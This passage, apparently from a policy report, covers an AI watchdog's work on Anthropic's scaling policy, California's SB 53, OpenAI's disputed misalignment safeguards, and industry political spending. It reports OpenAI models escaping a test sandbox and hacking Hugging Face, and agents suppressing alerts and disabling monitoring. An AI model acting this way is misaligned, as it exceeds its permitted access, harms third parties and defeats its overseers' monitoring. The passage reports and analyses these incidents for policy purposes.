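Anthropic kept its promise formally in place for nearly two and a half years, so "easily" may be a little unfair. But the damage to its reputation, which was Johnston's first reason, is hard to find. In the newsletter that criticised the change, the Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic was gaining more than a million users a day. The quarrel with the Pentagon may have brought in many of them, and few had probably read the scaling policy. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still ranked Anthropic first in five of their six areas. Investors bought $81 billion of its shares in the autumn.

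One explanation is that customers and reviewers compare companies. A supermarket that abandons a cage-free pledge looks worse than competitors that have kept theirs, but Anthropic's closest competitors offered nothing better. According to the Center for AI Safety, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing a model it considered highly dangerous.

Johnston's organisation, The Midas Project, later took the opposite view. In its newsletter that spring, Gallagher quoted Hermle and Leicht's prediction, introducing it with "This was predicted". She thought the promise had failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The Center for AI Safety called the change part of a race to the bottom, in which each company's weaker promises speed up development and push the others to weaken theirs.

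Neither group, nor anyone else, appears to have started a campaign to restore the promise. The Humane League has campaigned since 2019 against food companies that go back on their pledges, so a similar campaign was an obvious step for anyone copying its methods. Anthropic also seemed a promising target, because in 2025 it had answered The Midas Project within days about the White House commitments missing from its website. But that deletion was, by Anthropic's account, a mistake, and the company gave up nothing by fixing it. If it had restored the promise to stop, it could have lost its place at the frontier. By Johnston's rule about when companies give in, a small campaign had very little chance of winning the promise back. The marchers in March did not ask for it back, and by making their demand conditional, they largely accepted Anthropic's argument about its rivals.

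The change also bears on the argument over ControlAI's 2023 advertisements. Connor Leahy and his allies thought that scaling policies mainly gave politicians an excuse not to act. Anthropic dropped the central promise of the best-known policy when keeping it looked too burdensome, which helps their case. But Anthropic's known pauses in training came in the summer and autumn of 2026, after it had dropped the promise. The written commitment may have affected its conduct less than either side assumed.

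### What California's law requires

SB 53 was the California legislature's second attempt to regulate frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed this one in September 2025. Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI later subpoenaed, co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it.

According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the bill covers any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earns more than $500 million a year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it handles "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that its model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

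The other main duties are as follows:

- With each new frontier model, the company publishes a report on its risk assessments. A system card can serve as this report.
- If the company makes a material change to its framework, it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- It tells the state's emergency office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
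- It does not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, or about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the committee. A company decides for itself what is too dangerous and which safeguards to use, and the law then requires it to follow those decisions. Before passing the bill, legislators cut a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

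A company that wants to keep its freedom can therefore promise very little in its legal framework. Anthropic had already published its legal framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, separately from its scaling policy. Gallagher found the framework much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic could thus remove its promise to stop in February without changing the document that the law enforced. Even if the promise had been in the legal framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification.

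### The disputed line in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates its cybersecurity abilities as "High", a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. The model had passed the thresholds on tests of solving professional hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking a simulated network. OpenAI chose the High rating because it could not rule out that the model would also succeed against well-defended targets in the real world.

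The rating carries duties under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework lists these duties in a table, and the row for High cybersecurity contains the following:

| Column | What the row contains, in brief |
|---|---|
| Ability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking |
| Risk | More cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets round OpenAI's own controls |
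| Safeguards | Security controls; protections against misuse by customers; protections against misalignment; help for defenders |

The dispute concerned the safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging its work or hiding what it can do. The line begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and, after a reference to an appendix, continues "for large-scale internal deployment". Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff.

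The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February, five days after the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

OpenAI itself had acknowledged, in a note in the system card, that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs the protections. The company said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and it promised to clarify the wording in later versions of the framework.

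Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updating the plan before the release. After reading the documents, he said, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before releasing the model. Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", because the law required a company only to choose its own plan, keep to it and be honest about it.

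### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading makes some sense. The row includes the words "in conjunction with", and the last column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each protection is meant for a particular risk. The only risk in the row that involves a model getting out of OpenAI's control is the one that mentions autonomy. If the model is not autonomous enough for that to happen, protections against it could seem unnecessary.

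The plain wording still favours The Midas Project. The line about misalignment already states one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have added autonomy as a second. At least one outside reader took the line at face value long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating. It added the word "probably", though, so the text may not have been perfectly clear even then.

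Another table in the framework also poses a problem for OpenAI. Under long-range autonomy, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response when a model rates High in any of the main categories. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High in both biology and cybersecurity. This is not conclusive, because the table calls these responses only "potential". But OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of how staff used the model would not have been adequate for such a report. The monitoring was done afterwards, so it might reveal misbehavior by the model but could not prevent it.

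OpenAI also had trouble showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The one substitute it named was TerminalBench, on which the model scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks on its own. According to OpenAI's own system card, US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still finding new results after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. This does not show that the model can complete an attack without human direction, but it hardly rules that out.

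In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity with its handling of long-range autonomy. OpenAI had given the model a High rating for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model deserved one. If it could not rule out long-range autonomy either, it should have been equally cautious about that. The same standard would have required the protections even on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed line. The company's public replies do not address this point.

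The ambiguous wording might help OpenAI less in court than it did in the press because, as the committee describes the law, the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to follow the framework. A judge would still have to decide what the line meant, and no case over it is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

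### How the law changed the group's position

The Midas Project made this allegation without a petition, a protest or any other pressure on OpenAI's customers. The work required was comparing a 33-page system card with the framework, which suited a very small group. Mowshowitz thought the law's main advantage was that it made the complaint easier to explain. More people will notice a report that a company may have broken the law than will follow an argument about two columns of a table. A company also has to answer more carefully. OpenAI said publicly that it was complying with SB 53, and the law forbids such a statement if it is materially misleading.

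In return, the group lost control of what happened next. The attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty and can keep an investigation secret. Campaigners can offer to end a campaign if a company agrees to their demands, but The Midas Project could not offer to drop the matter if OpenAI added the protections. It also could not find out whether anyone had acted on its complaint.

The penalty was also small. The maximum fine for one violation was $1 million, and OpenAI was worth $730 billion. In the invented example used earlier, delaying a model for three months cost a developer $500 million, 500 times the fine. Even the $10 million penalty in the earlier version of the bill would not have changed the developer's decision not to delay. Mowshowitz wrote that if a few million dollars were the only concern, he would not have delayed the release by even a day. A public finding that OpenAI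 had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, particularly with regulators elsewhere, but somebody would have to make that finding.

Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had broken its framework, but he also thought it was unfair that the company was in legal trouble because it had made a good commitment and then been honest about not meeting it. A company that had promised or disclosed less would have been safer.

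### A second document with fewer promises

On 28 May, OpenAI published a new document to explain how it met its legal duties in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for managing the most serious risks, including practices that went beyond what the law required.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the framework that SB 53 requires. It divides cybersecurity abilities into three tiers, and the definition of the middle tier is almost the same as the old definition of High. But it does not list specific safeguards for each tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework omits the disputed line on misalignment. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's rule that OpenAI must halt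 development of a model at the highest level, Critical, until it has specified good enough safeguards.

If OpenAI released another model in the same way, The Midas Project would find it much harder to show a breach of this document. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote it because of the allegation. The company also needed a summary of its practices for the European Union's code, and Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary policies before anyone accused OpenAI. Still, both companies now had a detailed policy that they followed by choice and a vaguer one that the state could enforce. Gallagher had warned in the spring that if Anthropic responded to the law by minimising its commitments, other companies would do the same.

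SB 53 may still partly cover the detailed policies, because it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, as well as misleading statements about its legal framework. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework, a watchdog could argue that this broke the law. The argument would be less direct than the one in February, and OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception.

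Gallagher cites one defender of the loose standards, Dean Ball, who has argued that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best safety practices. She agrees with him about lawmakers but wants an independent body to set the standards. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

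### The hack the law did not cover

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had first broken out of a test environment. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Johnston returned to the February dispute in an interview with Fortune, saying that the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

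His question was fair, because these models had reportedly worked on their own for days. It does not prove he was right in February, since they were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex. But the disputed row of the Preparedness Framework had described this danger. It mentions models that bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", and a sandbox is the kind of isolated environment these models escaped from.

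Johnston and Calvin also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, they had. He admitted some doubt, because one test for the level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI knew how severe the flaws found by these models were. OpenAI did not give Fortune a specific answer. On 18 August it announced that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security. The old promise to halt therefore seems to have had some effect, although the hack had just given OpenAI a strong reason to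 slow down anyway.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion may not cover this test, because the committee's analysis describes an exception for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Even then, the prosecution would have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI and that the incident meant a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies report incidents to the state's emergency office in confidence, so a watchdog might never hear of even a reportable one.

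On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no other major AI company had asked for changes to the law. Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers still found it strange that a model could be dangerous before its release. He found it "a little funny" that OpenAI spoke of having supported the law. OpenAI's strategy chief had insisted in 2025 that the company never opposed the bill, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against it.

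The request would have closed a real gap, but OpenAI did not mention bringing back the audits or the larger fine. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the monitoring. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. Advocacy groups can claim little credit for OpenAI's change of position, because the hack is enough to explain it and Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure on 3 August.

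### California sues under other laws

By early September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI over the hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53.

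Bonta sued on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which in law means endangering the community at large, and of deceiving the public with its promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

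The suit does not appear to use SB 53 or The Midas Project's allegation. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the suit because it did not require OpenAI to report the hack and its fines are tiny compared with the profits Bonta wants. Some of his complaints resemble the group's. He points out that OpenAI's agents suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring while in use inside the company. The protections that The Midas Project found missing in February were supposed to deal with such misbehaviour. But OpenAI itself reported the problem in October, so Bonta could have learned of it without the group.

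The case gives some support to the part of Johnston's 2024 argument he was least sure of, that safety promises can expose a company to claims of deception. No court has yet ruled on it. A similar claim over Anthropic's scaling policy would be harder to bring, because Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing its promise and explained why.

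## Investigating the industry's political spending, 2026

In January 2026, The Midas Project's publication, Model Republic, ran *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026). The story compared posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who were attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from going to China. It did not ask any company to adopt a policy. The posts were suspiciously similar, and Johnston thought they hinted at a coordinated effort. Model Republic asked in the headline whether someone was paying for the posts, but similar wording can only suggest this, not prove it.

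With California's law in force, people in the industry were spending heavily to influence who would write the next one, so it made sense for the group to investigate that spending. This was harder than comparing two versions of a published safety framework, because political consultants seldom publish their invoices.

### The super PAC and its nonprofit arm

Leading the Future, the AI industry's first big super PAC, launched in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that it would put $100 million towards AI-friendly politicians in both parties. The group wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

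The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who favoured unwelcome regulation and rewarding possible allies. Leading the Future's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, previously Fairshake's main spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, who heads the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory.

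Brockman and his wife Anna gave the super PAC $25 million in September 2025. It received $50.8 million in total, according to federal filings covered by Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Everything-PR reports more than $125 million for 2025. The difference is probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid, including another $25 million from the Brockmans.

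Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs ads and does not have to name its donors. Nathan Leamer is the nonprofit's executive director.

OpenAI says it has given neither organisation money or other support. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC but says he has no part in running it. Many people in Washington don't distinguish the super PAC from OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said congressional offices routinely describe what "OpenAI wants" and then list what Leading the Future wants. In June Leamer called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied being one.

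### A news site with no reporters

Model Republic's best-documented investigation began in April, when Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that had fought OpenAI's subpoena, received an emailed interview request from a "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site. The questions were loaded, and Chen would only take written answers. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston.

Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human work. The site's own code was better evidence, since detectors make mistakes. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the code Acutus sent to every visitor's browser included its private editing tools. These had a box for background information "for the AI to use", a button to generate a draft,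 and references to an "AI interviewer", which suggests that Chen was software.

The site also exposed its editing records. An automated reviewer flagged problems in each draft, and the median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles while the reviewer had them marked as needing revision.

Working out who was behind the site took more guesswork. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often suited Novus's clients, which included Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory.

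| Claim | Johnston's evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of the articles | The site's code and editing records | Very little |
| Novus ran the site | Hynes's posts, his appearance as a source, and topics that matched Novus's clients | A contract or other record naming Novus as the operator |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's published client list | What the work was |
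| Leading the Future paid for articles | Moffatt's role in both organisations, and similar talking points | Any record of a payment |

Johnston hedged with phrases such as "appears" and "if I'm right", but the headline called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" and the article suggested that OpenAI itself was funding the site. That goes further than the evidence, since the known money came from Brockman and his wife. Only about 15% of the site's articles were about AI, so the super PAC was at most one customer among several. Landymore, in *Pressing Matter*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

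Leading the Future then replied, of the platform, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and said it had ended its work with that vendor. This confirmed a connection between the super PAC and the platform, but not that the super PAC had ordered or knowingly paid for the articles. The denial may well be true, because political networks hire contractors who hire other contractors.

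Acutus had published nothing new by early August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The site's silence and the super PAC's decision to drop a vendor in response to the article are the clearest results of any investigation by the group, but they are small. Hardly anyone had read Acutus, and a reader of Model Republic thought the whole thing annoying and deceptive but "largely inconsequential".

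### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

The next revelation came from the journalist Taylor Lorenz rather than The Midas Project. In May she reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting Build American AI's message about the threat of Chinese AI. Lorenz had received an invitation to take part, and other influencers confirmed the details. Some posts were labeled as advertising but didn't name the advertiser, according to excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). Lorenz's evidence was firmer than Johnston's evidence about Acutus's funding, because it included a briefing document from Build American AI and an agency employee's description of the campaign's aims.

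Johnston reported that pornographic bot accounts were boosting posts by groups tied to the super PAC. The boosting is weak evidence of who paid for the bots, because anyone can buy bots to promote someone else's posts.

In June Lorenz and The Midas Project published a joint investigation of anonymous accounts on X, including "Doomers are dumb", which mocked critics of AI, and "John Doomer", which posed as a critic. "John Doomer" had posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" about two weeks before the April attack on Sam Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC had blamed that kind of language for the attack, so it would be serious if their own side had produced it.

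Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, partly based on who spread the posts. Almost all the amplification came from people affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto, and from Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had defended the subpoenas. People can repost a joke simply because they saw it and liked it, so the reposts do not show who wrote or paid for the posts.

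The Tech Oversight Project, an ally that had worked with The Midas Project on *The OpenAI Files*, was less careful in describing the findings. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states the funding as fact in its headline, while the text describes accounts "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. Readers of the newsletter would have come away with a stronger claim than the summary supported. Neither this newsletter nor Obsolete, which also summarised the investigation, includes a reply from the network about the accounts.

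### Brockman's second $25 million

On 30 September The New York Times reported that the Brockmans would not give Leading the Future the second half of a promised $50 million. If the $125 million total for 2025 included promises, the missing $25 million was a fifth of it. The Brockmans' decision is the largest change that anyone could plausibly connect to The Midas Project's work.

Brockman never announced the decision, but the Times obtained a message he sent to OpenAI staff in June. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and distracting people there, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He also said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it", according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim,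 2026). The Brockmans' representative and Leading the Future both declined to comment to the Times.

OpenAI's employees had the most obvious influence on him. Some had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and he addressed his message to them. Lovely (2026) uses internal messages to credit the employees in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, though it had an interest in making its opponent look beaten.

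In April, The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, according to the project's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*. QuitGPT collected boycott pledges over Brockman's political gifts, but The Midas Project is not known to have asked him to withhold the money.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and employees announced that month that they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. In September, more than 100 Democratic campaign workers signed a letter against Leading the Future's money. These events all came after Brockman's message, so they can't have caused his decision, though they may have kept him from changing his mind.

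The timing is also a problem for The Midas Project. Leading the Future had told the Times that the second payment would arrive in the first three months of 2026, so it was already late when Model Republic published its article on Acutus in April. Brockman may have been slow to pay and then decided against it after bad publicity that spring, or he may have had doubts before Johnston wrote about the fake reporters. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

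The Midas Project most likely helped by giving employees something to be embarrassed about. Brockman complained that the super PAC "keeps" reflecting on OpenAI, and between April and June much of the bad news about the PAC came from Johnston, Lorenz or both. But Leading the Future was also making enemies through its election spending, and WIRED's story would have run without The Midas Project. The group probably deserves some credit for the backlash, but very little for the decision.

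By Johnston's own rule about when a target gives in, this was also an easy concession. Brockman gave up whatever influence the $25 million would have bought, but he kept the money, so even mild discomfort could have been enough to persuade him.

Leading the Future had plenty of money, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, but it became more cautious. Shortly before the November elections, Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Model Republic could not have caused anger on that scale.

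### A campaign with nothing to sign

Like the egg campaigners, Model Republic attacked its target's reputation, but it didn't ask the target to sign a pledge. Leading the Future dropped a vendor but could still expect another article the following month.

This is normal for journalism. A reporter who offered to stop publishing in return for a concession would be behaving badly, and readers would rightly distrust the next story. But it means the investigations were not a corporate campaign. Leading the Future also had no customers to lose, and its critics most wanted it to stop doing what its donors had created it to do.

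OpenAI would have been a more promising target. Campaigners could have asked it to adopt a rule that its senior executives would not fund super PACs working on AI policy. OpenAI could have accepted this on its own, and federal filings would have let anyone check most of the donations. It took a step in this direction in June, when it published a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". But that statement requires nothing of the company and leaves executives free to donate. Brockman's message was private and applied only "at this time", so he could give again before the next election without breaking a promise to anyone outside the company.

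### Who pays the watchdogs

Investigators looked into who was secretly paying for political messages, and critics asked who was funding the investigators. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. OpenAI had made a narrower complaint during the subpoena dispute, that its critics' backers might own shares in its competitors.

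Sacks's version is hard to believe as an account of public opinion. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centres there. Worries about electricity, water and jobs explain such votes better than grants to AI safety groups do.

The narrower complaint is stronger, because Jaan Tallinn gave a grant to The Midas Project and was an early investor in Anthropic, which has taken a side in the political fight. Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to Public First, the network that opposes Leading the Future, and the company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. An article that damages Leading the Future therefore helps the side Anthropic has funded, whatever its author intended. By late June, "pro-safety" super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and "pro-innovation" ones $22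 million, according to Fortune (2026).

The AI safety side also hides donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be more open, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without having to say where the money came from. Model Republic exists to expose this sort of arrangement, but its stories on Acutus, the bots and the anonymous accounts all covered the industry's side.

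The Midas Project has responded by citing its rule against taking industry money. A better defence is that readers did not have to trust the group about Acutus. Anyone could open the site's code and look for the button that generated a story, and Leading the Future confirmed the link to its vendor. This defence is weaker for the anonymous accounts, because readers must rely more on the investigators' judgement about what a pattern of reposts means.

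One Model Republic reader, who admired the Acutus article, pointed out that the publication's "about" page named no author and that the article should have explained who paid for it. Johnston had received similar criticism of The Midas Project's website in 2024. His name was on the article, and he could easily have added a short note on funding beneath it.
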